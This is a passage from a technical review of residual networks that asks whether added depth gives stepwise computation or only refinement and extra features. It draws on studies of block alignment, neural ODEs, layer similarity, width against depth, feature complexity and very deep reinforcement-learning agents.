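The argument is only suggestive. Training only needs the sum to be negative, so one block could raise the loss if a later one lowered it by more. The approximation also fails for large corrections. And a block can't follow the gradient exactly, because the gradient depends on the correct label and the network receives only the image.

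Jastrzębski and colleagues therefore measured the cosine between each block's correction and the gradient in four residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. A cosine of −1 means the correction points directly opposite the gradient, and 0 means the two are at right angles. The average cosine was negative for every block, and more negative for later blocks.

For the last block of a 110-layer ResNet, however, the cosine was only about −0.1. The activations there consist of 4,096 numbers, and a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, so the effect is real. But the square of the cosine is 0.01, so 99% of the correction, measured by squared length, points in directions that don't change the loss to first order. A negative cosine also doesn't establish that a block refines existing features, because a block that combined wheels and windows into a new "car" feature would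 lower the loss too.

### Early and late blocks

Two of the four networks were unusual designs with almost no ordinary convolutions outside their blocks. One had ten blocks at a single resolution, and the other had three such groups with average pooling between them. In both, the first few blocks made corrections up to twice as large as their input, while later blocks made much smaller ones. Deleting the first block ruined accuracy, but deleting most later blocks hardly affected it. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that early blocks learn new representations and later blocks refine them.

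The split between early blocks that build representations and late blocks that refine them was much weaker in the 110-layer ResNet and in a wide ResNet with 12 blocks, so it is not a general rule for residual networks. Both networks have extra convolutions between stages, and Jastrzębski and colleagues suggest that these layers change the representation. This fits the proposal that new representations arise between stages.

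To test what refinement does, the researchers looked at borderline pictures, whose classification would flip if the probability changed by less than 10%. The last five blocks of the 110-layer network corrected many of these but somewhat increased the loss on pictures that were already classified correctly. The researchers then ran the last block 20 more times, which made the activations explode unless the corrections were scaled down. With scaling, accuracy on about 51 borderline test pictures rose from 43% to 53%, a gain of about five pictures. The loss fell on the training pictures but rose on the test pictures. Repeating the last block can apparently help, but these results suggest that little useful refinement remained.

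### Using one block many times

If the later blocks of a stage all perform the same refinement, they should be able to share one set of weights. The stage would then be a recurrent network, like the maze solvers. In *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, Liao and Poggio (2016) conjectured that very deep ResNets work well because they imitate the repeated processing that recognition requires. The visual pathway they describe has only about half a dozen areas, but signals can circulate within and between them. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, fairly small ResNets kept most of their accuracy when their blocks shared weights, as long as batch normalisation used separate statistics for each repetition.

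Jastrzębski and colleagues had more trouble when they tried this on deeper networks. They shared weights among all blocks from the fifth onward in each stage of a 110-layer ResNet. Applying the same operation repeatedly made the activations explode at the start of training, and the trained network did worse than a 38-layer one with a similar number of weights. Normalising each repetition separately, with a smaller initial scale, fixed most of this. The table gives test errors after the fix.

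| Network | Weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 layers, nothing shared | 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| 110 layers, later blocks shared | 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| 182 layers, later blocks shared | 0.58 million | 6.97% | 29.33% |
| 110 layers, nothing shared | 1.7 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |

On CIFAR-10, repeating blocks captured a little under half of the benefit of going from 38 layers to 110. On CIFAR-100, doing so captured none of the benefit at 110 layers and only a small part at 182. If the later blocks of an ordinary ResNet all did the same thing, sharing their weights should have preserved almost all of the benefit. So the blocks are not interchangeable, even if the extra weights help only by letting the network store more.

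*The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) compared networks that repeat one module with networks that stack different modules, and found that accuracy changed with depth in nearly the same way for both. On CIFAR-10, a residual network that repeated one module and had 12 million weights did almost exactly as well as a 15-layer residual network that stacked different modules and had 31 million. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 76.48% accuracy, and a version in which layers of matching shape shared weights reached 75.13%.

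The networks were also similar in their intermediate layers. Linear probes on four successive blocks of a 19-layer residual network classified 81.6%, 86.9%, 89.8% and 90.6% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. On four repetitions of a single block, the figures were 82.3%, 87.5%, 89.4% and 90.3%. Feature visualisation showed that the same filter in the repeated block responded to edges and textures in early repetitions and to more complex patterns in later ones.

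This is possible because the filter's input changes. A filter that combines neighbouring lines into longer shapes, for example, will build small curves from edges on the first pass and larger outlines from those curves on the next. Because a repeated operation can produce a new representation on every pass, successful weight sharing doesn't prove that a network is refining a single estimate. Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained their networks with the repetition already in place. Their results show that a hierarchy of features doesn't need separate layers, but they don't show that the layers of an ordinary ResNet all do the same job.

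### States on a straight line

Comparing how separately trained blocks respond to their inputs is a more direct way to check whether they do the same thing. *Residual Alignment* (Li and Papyan, 2024) compares them using the residual Jacobian, a table of slopes that describes how each number in a block's correction changes when each number in its input changes slightly. A small change along one of the input directions that affect the correction most changes the correction along a matching output direction. The ratio of the second change's size to the first's is called the singular value.

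In trained residual networks they found four properties:

- As a picture passes through the blocks, its successive activations lie at equal intervals along a straight line.
- The strongest input and output directions agree with each other, and they are nearly the same from block to block.
- In fully connected residual networks, the number of directions that matter is at most the number of classes.
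- The largest singular value falls in inverse proportion to depth, so it is about 1/*i* for block *i*.

The equal spacing follows from the other three properties. Li and Papyan proved this for two classes, assuming that the slopes describe each block exactly. With two classes there is only one shared direction. Let the activations entering block 1 have a component *a* along it. Block *i* multiplies this component by 1 + 1/*i* and leaves everything else alone, so before block *k* it has become *a* times

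$$\Big(1+\tfrac{1}{1}\Big)\Big(1+\tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\cdots\Big(1+\tfrac{1}{k-1}\Big) = k$$

Each block adds the same amount to the component, which grows from *a* to 2*a*, 3*a* and so on. Li and Papyan compare the network to a set of conveyor belts, one for each class, that carry pictures in a fixed direction at constant speed.

This sounds much like the "massaging" that the forum commenter described in 2020. The alignment also comes from training with skip connections, since it was absent at the start of training and didn't appear in networks without them.

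The finding applies to only part of an ordinary classifier, though. In a 34-layer network, the pattern in the singular values held only for roughly the last ten of the 16 blocks. The properties hold for training images, but at the boundary between classes the spacing grows exponentially instead. Li and Papyan also used unusually strong weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights and, they found, strengthens the alignment. Their convolutional networks reached 87–89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 93% for Jastrzębski and colleagues' 32-layer ResNet.

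The early blocks have to put a picture on the right conveyor belt before the later blocks can carry it along, and Li and Papyan suggest that most mistakes happen at this early stage. So the massaging objection seems right about the late blocks of these networks, but the measurements are compatible with a short computation in steps before them.

### Why small steps cannot fold

Taken to its limit, the idea of many small corrections turns a residual network into a differential equation. Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019), in *Augmented Neural ODEs*, start from a block that adds $\Delta t\, f(h, t)$ to its input. As the steps get smaller and more numerous, the change per unit of time becomes a derivative:

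$$\frac{dh}{dt} = f(h, t)$$

In a neural ODE (ordinary differential equation), the activations follow a continuous path instead of jumping from block to block. This model cannot learn some very simple functions. Suppose it works with a single number and has to send −1 to 1 and 1 to −1. The two paths would have to meet on the way, but the equation allows only one path onward from each value at each time, so they could not separate again. When Dupont and colleagues trained a neural ODE on this task, it sent every input to 0, which was the best possible compromise.

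A similar limit applies to separate blocks if their corrections are gentle enough. Suppose a block acts on one number, $g(x) = x + F(x)$, and the slope of $F$ never exceeds some *K* below 1 in size. For any two inputs with *a* < *b*,

$$g(b) - g(a) = (b - a) + F(b) - F(a) \ge (1 - K)(b - a) > 0$$

The larger input always gives the larger output, so $g$ is strictly increasing. A stack of any number of such blocks is also strictly increasing, so it cannot compute the tent map, which sends 0.25 and 0.75 to the same value. The residual block that does compute the tent map has a correction with a slope of −3 on the right half of the interval.

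The proof's condition depends on the slope of the correction, which can be steep even when the correction is small. Adding 0.01 sin(200*x*) changes *x* by at most 0.01, but the slope of this correction reaches 2, so the result rises and falls as *x* increases. These folds are tiny, because two inputs can give the same output only if they are within 0.02 of each other. The small layer responses that He and colleagues measured therefore rule out large folds within a single block, but they don't show that the blocks meet the proof's condition on slope.

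With more dimensions, a block whose correction changes by at most *K* times as much as its input, for *K* below 1, never gives the same output for two different inputs. *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) gives 1 − *K* and 1 + *K* as the exact bounds on the factor by which the distance between two inputs changes. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) describes how to recover the input from an output *y* by starting with a guess and repeatedly replacing it with $y - F(\text{guess})$. For $F(x) = -0.5x$ and *y* = 1, the guesses 1, 1.5, 1.75 approach 2, which is the correct input because $2 + F(2) = 2 - 1 = 1$.

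The restriction that two inputs can never merge matters little in practice, because with *K* = 0.5, ten blocks can bring two pictures about a thousand times closer together, which for most purposes is the same as merging them. The inability to rearrange inputs is a more serious limitation. *Approximation Capabilities of Neural ODEs and Invertible Residual Networks* (2019) shows that neural ODEs without extra dimensions cannot model a class of functions that includes the swap of −1 and 1, even though the swap is continuous and reversible.

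### Two ways out

Larger jumps avoid the problem. A single block with $F(x) = -2x$ sends −1 to 1 and 1 to −1, because both points skip the place where their paths would cross. In *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets*, Kuehn, Kuntz and Wöhrer (2026) studied how large the jumps must be when the network has no more dimensions than its input. They looked at critical points, where the output is flat in every direction, as at the top of a hill. A smooth function that is high inside a circle and low outside it must have a critical point.

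They proved that networks with smooth activation functions have no critical points, whatever their depth, if the corrections are weak enough relative to the shortcut. Under some conditions on the weights, this is also true if the corrections dominate completely, because the network then behaves like a plain one. A rough balance between the corrections and the shortcut avoids both cases. When they trained narrow ResNets to separate the inside of a circle from the ring around it, standard starting weights usually worked. With much smaller starting weights, the trained network misclassified points in a "tunnel" through the ring.

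Extra dimensions help even when every step is small. Suppose a network starts with the pair (*x*, 0) and each of ten blocks adds 0.1 *t*(*x*) to the second number, where *t* is the tent map. The first number never changes, and no correction has a slope above 0.2. After ten blocks the second number equals *t*(*x*), so a later layer that takes only this number as input receives the interval folded in half. Another ten blocks could fold the interval again and store the result in a third number.

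Dupont and colleagues gave their neural ODEs spare dimensions by adding channels of zeros to the images. With the same number of weights, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 60.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.4% to 98.2% on handwritten digits. Ordinary ResNets already have spare dimensions. The 110-layer CIFAR network, for example, turns 3,072 pixel values into 16,384 activations before its first residual block. The no-folding argument therefore limits narrow networks with gentle blocks, but it gives little reason to think that image classifiers can't compute in steps. It does suggest looking for the steps in channels that a stage fills gradually while keeping the old information alongside.

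### When layers look alike

If each block changes the running sum only slightly, neighbouring layers should hold nearly the same information. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares which pictures two layers represent as similar, and ranges from 0 for no match to 1 for a complete match.

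Nguyen and colleagues found that large ResNets had long runs of layers with very similar activations, mostly in the last two stages. They call this block structure. It appeared when networks were wide or deep relative to the amount of training data, and smaller networks also developed it when trained on fewer images. Inside these runs, linear probe accuracy hardly improved from layer to layer. Removing blocks from the middle stage had little effect on networks with this structure, but a larger effect on networks without it.

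A high score can hide a good deal of change, however. In layers with block structure, one direction in the activations accounted for most of the variation between pictures, and the network passed it along almost intact. When the researchers removed this direction, most of the similarity disappeared. Suppose that in two layers the same pattern accounts for 90% of the variation, and the other 10% follows a single pattern in each layer, with the two patterns unrelated. Their CKA is

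$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.99$$

A tenth of the variation could therefore hold an entirely new result at every layer while barely changing the score. The ReLUs in the layers inside the runs also switched on and off about as often as those elsewhere, so these layers were not inactive.

Addition itself makes layers look alike, as Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, showed. They define a network's effective depth from the CKA scores $s_{ij}$ between all pairs of its *L* layers, in a formula that amounts to

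$$D = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}}$$

where the sum includes each layer's score of 1 with itself. If all layers are identical, *D* is 1, and if they have nothing in common, it is *L*.

Now suppose that every block adds something completely unrelated to what the others add, with the same pattern of variation. The state after 10 blocks is a sum of 10 updates, and the state after 11 blocks contains all of those plus one more. Their similarity works out at 10/11, or 0.91. In general it is *i*/*j* for an earlier layer *i* and a later layer *j*. Putting these values into the formula gives

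$$D = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

which is below 2 at any depth. With 54 blocks it is 1.96, even though every block did something different. A low effective depth is therefore no evidence that a network wastes its layers.

Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen language models, and fifteen had an effective depth roughly 20–44% below this reference value, so their updates were more alike than unrelated ones would be. But versions with random weights had an effective depth of the same order. The ratio of effective depth to number of layers was 0.037 for the trained OLMo-2-7B and 0.036 for the random version.

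They didn't test image classifiers, though the arithmetic applies to any running sum. This arithmetic can't fully explain block structure, because Nguyen and colleagues also found block structure after removing the shortcuts, and smaller ResNets lacked it even though they add up their corrections in the same way. The evidence that those runs of layers are redundant comes mainly from the probes and the removed blocks, and the similarity scores add little.

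### Refinement as an algorithm

Even if every block in a stage did nothing but refine one estimate, the network could still be computing in steps. Consider a block that receives a number *a*, keeps it unchanged, and updates a second number *h*:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + 0.2\,(a - h_k^2)$$

For *a* = 2 and a starting value of 1, repeating the block produces 1.2, 1.312, 1.368, 1.394, 1.405 and 1.410, converging to the square root of 2, about 1.414. This is gradient descent on the function $h^3/3 - ah$, whose slope is $h^2 - a$. The corrections shrink as the answer improves, neighbouring states look nearly identical, and deleting one of the six blocks changes the result only from 1.410 to 1.405. The usual measurements would therefore show every sign of massaging. Yet each update depends on the previous value of *h*, changing that value has predictable effects, and applying the block more times gives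 a better answer.

If successive blocks push the activations by the same amount in the same direction, one larger push can replace them all. To test whether the late blocks of an image classifier work this way or build on each other's results, researchers could replace a run of them with a single block that reads only the run's input and adds one straight push, trained to match the run's output. If the network's answers stayed the same, the run needed no intermediate results. If the answers changed, and a more flexible single block also failed, the later blocks in the run were probably using what the earlier ones had computed.

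## Whether more depth brings new functions or more features

Extra depth can give a network more features, meaning more detectors of the same complexity, or new functions, meaning outputs that need a longer chain of dependent steps. Extra width also adds features. Doubling a layer from 64 channels to 128 gives it 64 more weighted sums of the same inputs, each computed in a single step. If one wider block could replace a run of blocks, the run was adding features rather than making the computation longer.

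An extra residual block can add new functions or more features. If block 2 computes the same correction with or without block 1, a single block with both sets of filters side by side can replace the two, so two blocks with 64 internal channels each are equivalent to one block with 128. Block 2 adds a step only if its correction depends on what block 1 added. Kim and Lim measured this dependence in language models. For image classifiers, most of the evidence is less direct and comes from comparing networks of different shapes.

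### Width against depth in image classifiers

By 2016, improving accuracy by a fraction of a percent required nearly doubling the number of layers. In *Wide Residual Networks* (2016), Sergey Zagoruyko and Nikos Komodakis added channels instead of layers. They reported that a wide 16-layer network was more accurate than all earlier deep residual networks, including some with a thousand layers. They attributed the slow training of very deep networks to "diminishing feature reuse".

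Some of the deep networks' disadvantage came from how people trained them. *Weighted Residuals for Very Deep Networks* (2016) lists the original 1,202-layer ResNet at 92.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A 1,192-layer network with the same numbers of channels reached 94.9% when each block's correction had an adjustable weight, and 95.3% when dropout was added. This suggests that overfitting, which He and colleagues blamed, was not the only problem.

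Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNets of many depths and widths with the same settings, which makes the comparison fairer. In the table, a width of 4 means four times as many channels as in the standard CIFAR network.

| Layers | Width | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 92.0% | 67.8% |
| 56 | 1 | 94.2% | 73.3% |
| 164 | 1 | 94.4% | 73.9% |
| 14 | 4 | 95.4% | 77.0% |
| 38 | 4 | 95.5% | 78.6% |
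| 14 | 10 | 96.0% | 80.2% |
| 38 | 10 | 95.7% | 80.5% |

In the standard layout, the thin 164-layer network and the 14-layer network of width 4 have similar numbers of weights, about 2.6 million and 2.7 million. The wide network is more accurate by 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 points on CIFAR-100, even though it has only 6 blocks compared with 81 in the thin one. Depth helps thin networks most, and at width 10, going from 14 layers to 38 barely improves accuracy.

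For small photographs, a chain of about a dozen steps seems to be long enough, and extra weights help more as added features than as added steps. Several steps are still needed, though. Urban and colleagues trained student networks with one or two convolutional layers, and these were clearly worse than students with four, even when the shallower networks had far more weights.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked whether wide and deep networks make the same mistakes. They compared 100 networks with 62 layers to 100 networks with 14 layers and twice the width. Both groups had the same average accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they made mistakes on different images, and their mistakes differed much more than those of two groups with the same design.

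The ImageNet networks differed only in their third stage, which was made either wider or deeper. Accuracy differed significantly between the two designs for 419 of the 1,000 classes, compared with about 50 expected by chance. Three of the five classes where the wide networks had the largest advantage were scenes (seashore, library and bookshop). On the 68 classes of structures and geological formations, the wide networks scored 74.9% and the deep ones 74.6%. The deep networks did better on the 62 classes of consumer goods, scoring 72.4% against 72.1%, and both designs scored 81.6% on the 118 dog classes.

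With so many trained copies, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. A gap of 0.3 points is real, but it seems to reflect a slightly different mix of features. If the deeper networks had gained a function that the wide ones lacked, we would expect them to be far ahead on at least a few kinds of object.

In *The Effective Depth Paradox*, Fischer and Pitts (2026) trained four VGG networks, three ResNets and GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10 under the same protocol. They compared the number of layers with "effective depth", which for a ResNet is the average of its shortest and longest paths. Extra layers soon stopped helping the VGG networks but continued to help the ResNets. However, accuracy correlated about equally with the number of layers (0.94) and effective depth (0.93), and they accept that they cannot separate the two measures with only eight models.

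### Measuring the complexity of a feature

Accuracy is a crude measure of what extra blocks do because it reflects the combined effect of thousands of features. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) examined features one at a time in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*. They took a 50-layer ResNet with 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet and described the activations just before its final classifier as combinations of 10,000 directions, about five times the number of neurons. They treated each direction as a feature.

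To measure complexity, they trained linear probes at each depth of the network to predict the feature's final value. Let $R^2_\ell$ be the share of the feature's variation that the probe on layer $\ell$ predicts. For a feature with a variance of 1, the complexity score is

$$K = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} R^2_\ell$$

With four layers, for example, the probes for a colour feature might predict 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1 of its variation, which gives an average of 0.9 and a *K* of 0.1. Those for an insect-leg feature might predict 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, which gives an average of 0.35 and a *K* of 0.65. A high *K* therefore means the feature becomes readable only late in the network.

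Fel and colleagues grouped the features into 150 clusters and looked at 30 of them. The simplest included grass, sky, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. People and trademarks came in the middle. The most complex included ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs. It is surprising that curves were among the most complex, since InceptionV1 has curve detectors in the fifth of its 12 layers. Evidently, we can't tell much about how much computation a feature needs from a name such as "curve".

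They then traced the 100 simplest and 100 most complex features through the network. At each block, they used CKA to compare a feature's final value with the activations on the shortcut and with the correction computed on the main branch. For the simple features, the shortcut carried nearly all the information from about the third block on. For the complex ones, the similarity rose gradually on both branches.

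Part of this result follows from the definition, because a feature counts as simple only if early layers already contain it in readable form. But the definition would also allow all the complex features to appear suddenly in the last block, so their gradual growth is a separate finding. That growth is consistent with both a chain of steps and successive refinement of one estimate.

A high score also does not mean that a feature takes many steps to compute. For example, two yes-or-no features might be readable from the first block, while the last of 16 blocks computes whether they match. If all four combinations are equally common, no weighted sum of the two features predicts whether they match, so the probes score 0 for the first 15 blocks and 1 for the last. The complexity is then 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94, although computing the match takes only one block once the two simple features are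 available. Fel and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the score will be too high if a layer holds a feature in a form that a linear probe can't read.

### Whether the complex features matter

The final classifier is linear, so each feature adds its value times a weight to a class score. Fel and colleagues defined a feature's importance as the average size of this contribution. After the first pass through the training data, importance had no clear relation to complexity. By the end of training, the important features were mostly simple.

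Complex features also tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of about 0.5 between a feature's complexity and when it became readable. Among the top 1% of features by importance, complexity fell as training continued. Fel and colleagues compare this to sedimentation, with the most important features settling into earlier layers.

Accuracy fell noticeably when the researchers removed the most complex features step by step, which suggests that the late blocks do contribute to the network's decisions. They call these features "support features", which contribute little individually but a good deal together.

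Averaging also lowers the measured importance of rare features. A whisker feature that adds 5 points to a class score on one picture in 100 has an average contribution of 0.05. A sky feature that adds 0.2 points on half of all pictures has an average contribution of 0.1, even though it may never change the network's answer. Fel and colleagues note that importance is linked to how often a feature occurs, so a "less important" feature is not necessarily dispensable.

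The study covers one network and only partly settles whether more depth brings new functions or more features. The network's complex features depend on later blocks, so depth adds more than copies of early detectors. Only tracing the circuit behind a whisker detector could show how many dependent steps it takes to compute.

### Resetting layers to their starting weights

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained networks in the usual way, reset one layer's weights to their random starting values, and measured the error without retraining. They call a layer "ambient" if this makes almost no difference and "critical" if it ruins the network's performance. Resetting a layer tests whether the network depends on what that layer learned, whereas deleting a block, as Veit and colleagues did, tests whether the network depends on the block at all.

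In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, only the first of three hidden layers was critical. The layers of VGG networks were likewise sensitive near the input and robust near the output. In ResNets, the critical layers were spread out and often included the first block of each stage. That fits the idea that new representations arise mainly between stages.

Zhang and colleagues also trained new networks in which they froze every block except the first of each stage at its random starting weights, and other networks without the frozen blocks. The table gives the test errors.

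| Network | Intact | One block reset (average) | Blocks frozen | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 layers | 8.40% | 9.77% | 11.74% | 9.23% |
| CIFAR-10, 152 layers | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.17% | 9.23% |
| ImageNet, 50 layers | 34.74% | 38.54% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| ImageNet, 101 layers | 32.78% | 33.84% | 36.03% | 41.50% |
| ImageNet, 152 layers | 31.74% | 32.42% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

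Removing the blocks leaves the same 14-layer network in each case, so the last column has only two values. The layers beyond those 14 lower the error by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10, but by almost ten points in the 152-layer network on ImageNet. Networks evidently use more of their depth on harder pictures, so conclusions from CIFAR-10 may not hold for larger tasks.

In the 152-layer ImageNet network, 46 of the 50 blocks were frozen at random weights, yet the error was 5.75 points lower than without them, which is more than half of the benefit of the extra depth. A frozen block can't contain a learned step such as "wheels and windows make a car". It can only supply a random non-linear mixture of its input, which the few trained blocks learn to use. This supports the "more features" view, though not consistently, since in the 50-layer network the error was higher with the frozen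 blocks than without them.

Layers that were robust when reset one at a time were generally not robust when reset together. Resetting all the non-critical blocks of a deep ResNet at once did serious damage, while resetting every other block did much less. As with deleted blocks, then, blocks that have little effect individually can matter together. Zhang and colleagues left batch normalisation out of their main experiments, which made their errors high. With batch normalisation and weight decay, the 152-layer network's ImageNet error was 22.6%. The difference between critical and ambient layers was still visible in such networks.

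*Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) similarly reports that, in speech recognition, larger models had more ambient layers and the division between ambient and critical layers became sharp only late in training.

### When the network settles on an answer

Later layers may matter for some pictures and not for others, which average errors can't show. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured this with "prediction depth". After each layer, they found the 30 training pictures whose activations were closest to those of a given picture and took a vote on their classes. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every vote matches the network's final answer. If the votes after five successive layers are cat, dog, cat, dog, dog and the final answer is "dog", the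 prediction depth is four.

In an 18-layer ResNet, some typical pictures already had the right neighbours in the raw pixels, while mislabelled and confusing pictures often settled only at the output. On average, pictures of clothing and house numbers settled earliest, followed by CIFAR-10 pictures and then CIFAR-100 pictures. Pictures settled in a similar order in networks trained from different starting weights and, to a lesser degree, in networks of different designs.

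Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on different samples of the data. Nearly all the networks gave the same answer for pictures whose answers settled in early layers, and that answer was more often correct. Networks also learned these pictures sooner in training. Pictures whose answers settled in later layers could get different answers depending on the training sample and the random start.

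A network's answer could settle later for hard pictures even if the network only summed evidence, so late settling does not show that hard pictures need a longer computation. Suppose that each block adds a score for "dog" minus "cat" without using any other block's result. If the scores for an easy picture are 2, 2, 1 and 2, the running total favours "dog" from the first block. If the scores for a confusing picture are −1, −2, 1 and 3, the total favours "dog" only after the last block.

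One of the group's own experiments supports this. When they changed a network so that its final scores favoured the winning class by a smaller margin, its predictions settled only in the last layers. So prediction depth depends on how decisive the evidence is as well as on how much processing a picture needs. Later layers are also not always better, since for one kind of difficult picture the vote in a middle layer was far more accurate than the network's final answer.

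### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

The clearest recent case for depth comes from agents that learn to reach goals. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained residual networks of up to 1,024 layers, while researchers in this area usually use two to five. Each layer connects every input to every unit, so the networks are not convolutional, and their inputs are short lists of numbers, such as joint positions. Each residual block has four layers.

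In the simulated tasks, a robot arm moves objects, or a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid has to reach a target, in some cases through a maze. The agent gets no demonstrations and no reward for partial progress. A critic network learns which states tend to follow which actions by telling states from the same run apart from states in other runs. An actor network learns to choose actions that the critic rates as likely to lead to the goal. The score is how many of 1,000 time steps the agent spends near the goal.

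| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm pushing an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Ant in a large maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant in a winding maze | 11 | 286 |
| Humanoid reaching a target | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |

Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising steadily, at 8 layers for the ant in the large maze and at 64 for the humanoid in the U-shaped maze. The humanoid's behaviour also changed, from falling over or throwing itself towards the target with 4 layers to walking upright with 16. In the U-shaped maze, a 64-layer agent struggled and collapsed near the wall, while a 256-layer agent learned to vault over it. Scores in that maze improved again with a 1,024-layer critic, but the actor was kept at 512 layers because it became unstable when deeper.

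Extra width helped much less than extra depth. Wang and colleagues widened the 4-layer network from 256 units per layer to as many as 2,048, but doubling its depth to 8 layers at the original width worked better in all three tasks they tried. Adding depth also takes fewer weights. A 32-layer network with 256 units per layer has about 2 million, while a 4-layer network with 2,048 units per layer has about 35 million.

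These results are the reverse of those on CIFAR, but the starting points differ. A 4-layer network here has a single residual block, so the first doublings of depth lengthen a very short chain of blocks. The 14-layer CIFAR networks already had six blocks. The CIFAR results would not lead one to expect the continued improvement at hundreds of layers.

A jump in the score doesn't prove that the network computes something new, because steady improvement in each part of a task can also cause one. Suppose the agent must get past ten obstacles in a row. If it passes each one half the time, it succeeds in about 0.1% of attempts. At 80% per obstacle it succeeds in 11%, and at 90% in 35%.

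The agents also collect their own training data, so a slightly better agent can gather better data and improve further. To separate depth's effect on learning from its effect on data collection, Wang and colleagues let one network collect the data while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when a deep network collected the data, but both did badly when a shallow network collected it. Depth therefore helped the network learn more from the same data, but only when the data covered enough of the task.

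Two further results suggest that the deep networks learned different functions. In the winding maze, the agent must first move away from the goal. The 4-layer critic rated places roughly by their straight-line distance to the goal, while the 64-layer critic's ratings followed the route through the maze. However, the maze never changes, so a network could memorise a rating for each place.

The other result makes memorising a less likely explanation. In a modest version of the extending test, Wang and colleagues trained the ant only on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested it on longer trips. With 4 layers, it completed only the easiest trip, at 4 units, while with 64 it sometimes reached the farthest goal, a trip of about 6 units. Nobody has yet looked inside these networks for intermediate results, so it is unclear whether they plan a route in steps as the Sokoban network does.

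The benefit of depth is also specific to the training method. Other common reinforcement learning algorithms gained little or nothing beyond four layers. Going from 4 layers to 64 made performance much worse in two of three tasks when training used a fixed set of past experience instead of new exploration. Replacing the smooth activation function with ReLU also weakened the gains.

### How the scale of each block affects what it learns

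Whether an added block learns something new also depends on how much the network scales down each block's correction, a design choice that has little to do with the task. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied residual networks that multiply every correction by $L^{-\alpha}$, where *L* is the number of blocks. The candidates for $\alpha$ lie between 0.5 and 1. Before training, the corrections point in random directions, so *L* of them add up to about $\sqrt{L}$ times the size of one. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scaled total therefore stays about the same size at any depth, while with a smaller $\alpha$ it grows without limit as blocks are added. With $\alpha = 1$, the random total shrinks towards zero as depth increases, but corrections that training has aligned can still add up to a substantial total.

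The scale matters because it determines how far each block's weights move during training. Every block should contribute about 1/*L* of the total change, which means that the weights must move by an amount in proportion to $L^{\alpha-1}$. Dey and colleagues work through a toy block that multiplies its input, $h$, by two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. If training changes them by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, the block's output changes by

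$$L^{-\alpha}\big(w_2\Delta_1 + w_1\Delta_2 + \Delta_1\Delta_2\big)\,h$$

The first two terms are the linearisation, the change one would predict from the slopes at the starting weights. The last term is what the linearisation misses. Take 100 blocks, with $w_1$, $w_2$ and $h$ all equal to 1:

| | Scale of the correction | Change in each weight | Linear part | Non-linear part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
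| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The linear part is the same size in both cases, but the non-linear part is 5% as large as the linear part with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 50% as large with $\alpha = 1$. With 10,000 blocks, the figure for $\alpha = 0.5$ falls to 0.5%, while the figure for $\alpha = 1$ stays at 50%. In general, the non-linear share shrinks as $1/\sqrt{L}$ when $\alpha = 0.5$ and stays constant only when $\alpha = 1$. Dey and colleagues confirmed both trends in simulations of the toy network.

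A layer is called "lazy" if it stays close to its linearisation in the weights. A lazy block with a ReLU still computes a non-linear function of the image, but its filters detect nearly what they detected at their random start, and training mostly changes how the block combines them. In a very deep network with $\alpha = 0.5$, an extra block therefore adds more random features and learns hardly any of its own. Later blocks can still respond to changes in earlier ones, so the whole network need not be as simple as its individual blocks.

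Earlier theorists had found a similar effect in width. An infinitely wide network trains exactly like its linearisation if its weights follow the neural tangent kernel scaling, but it keeps learning features under the mean-field scaling. For depth, Greg Yang and colleagues argued in 2023 that $\alpha = 0.5$ works best in practice, but Blake Bordelon and colleagues found in 2024 that $\alpha = 1$ allows better learning in very deep networks.

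Dey and colleagues tested the two settings on language transformers with up to 1.9 billion weights. With $\alpha = 1$, the learning rate that worked best for 2 layers also worked for 128, but with $\alpha = 0.5$ it did not, and the models were less accurate. This seems to contradict Dherin and Munn's finding that thousand-block image classifiers did better with $1/\sqrt{n}$ than with $1/n$. The experiments are hard to compare because Dey and colleagues trained a different kind of network and adjusted the learning rate and several other settings along with the scale. The two accounts also cover different effects, since Dherin and Munn's expansion describes how blocks affect one another's outputs, while Dey and colleagues' describes how far each block's learning is from linear.

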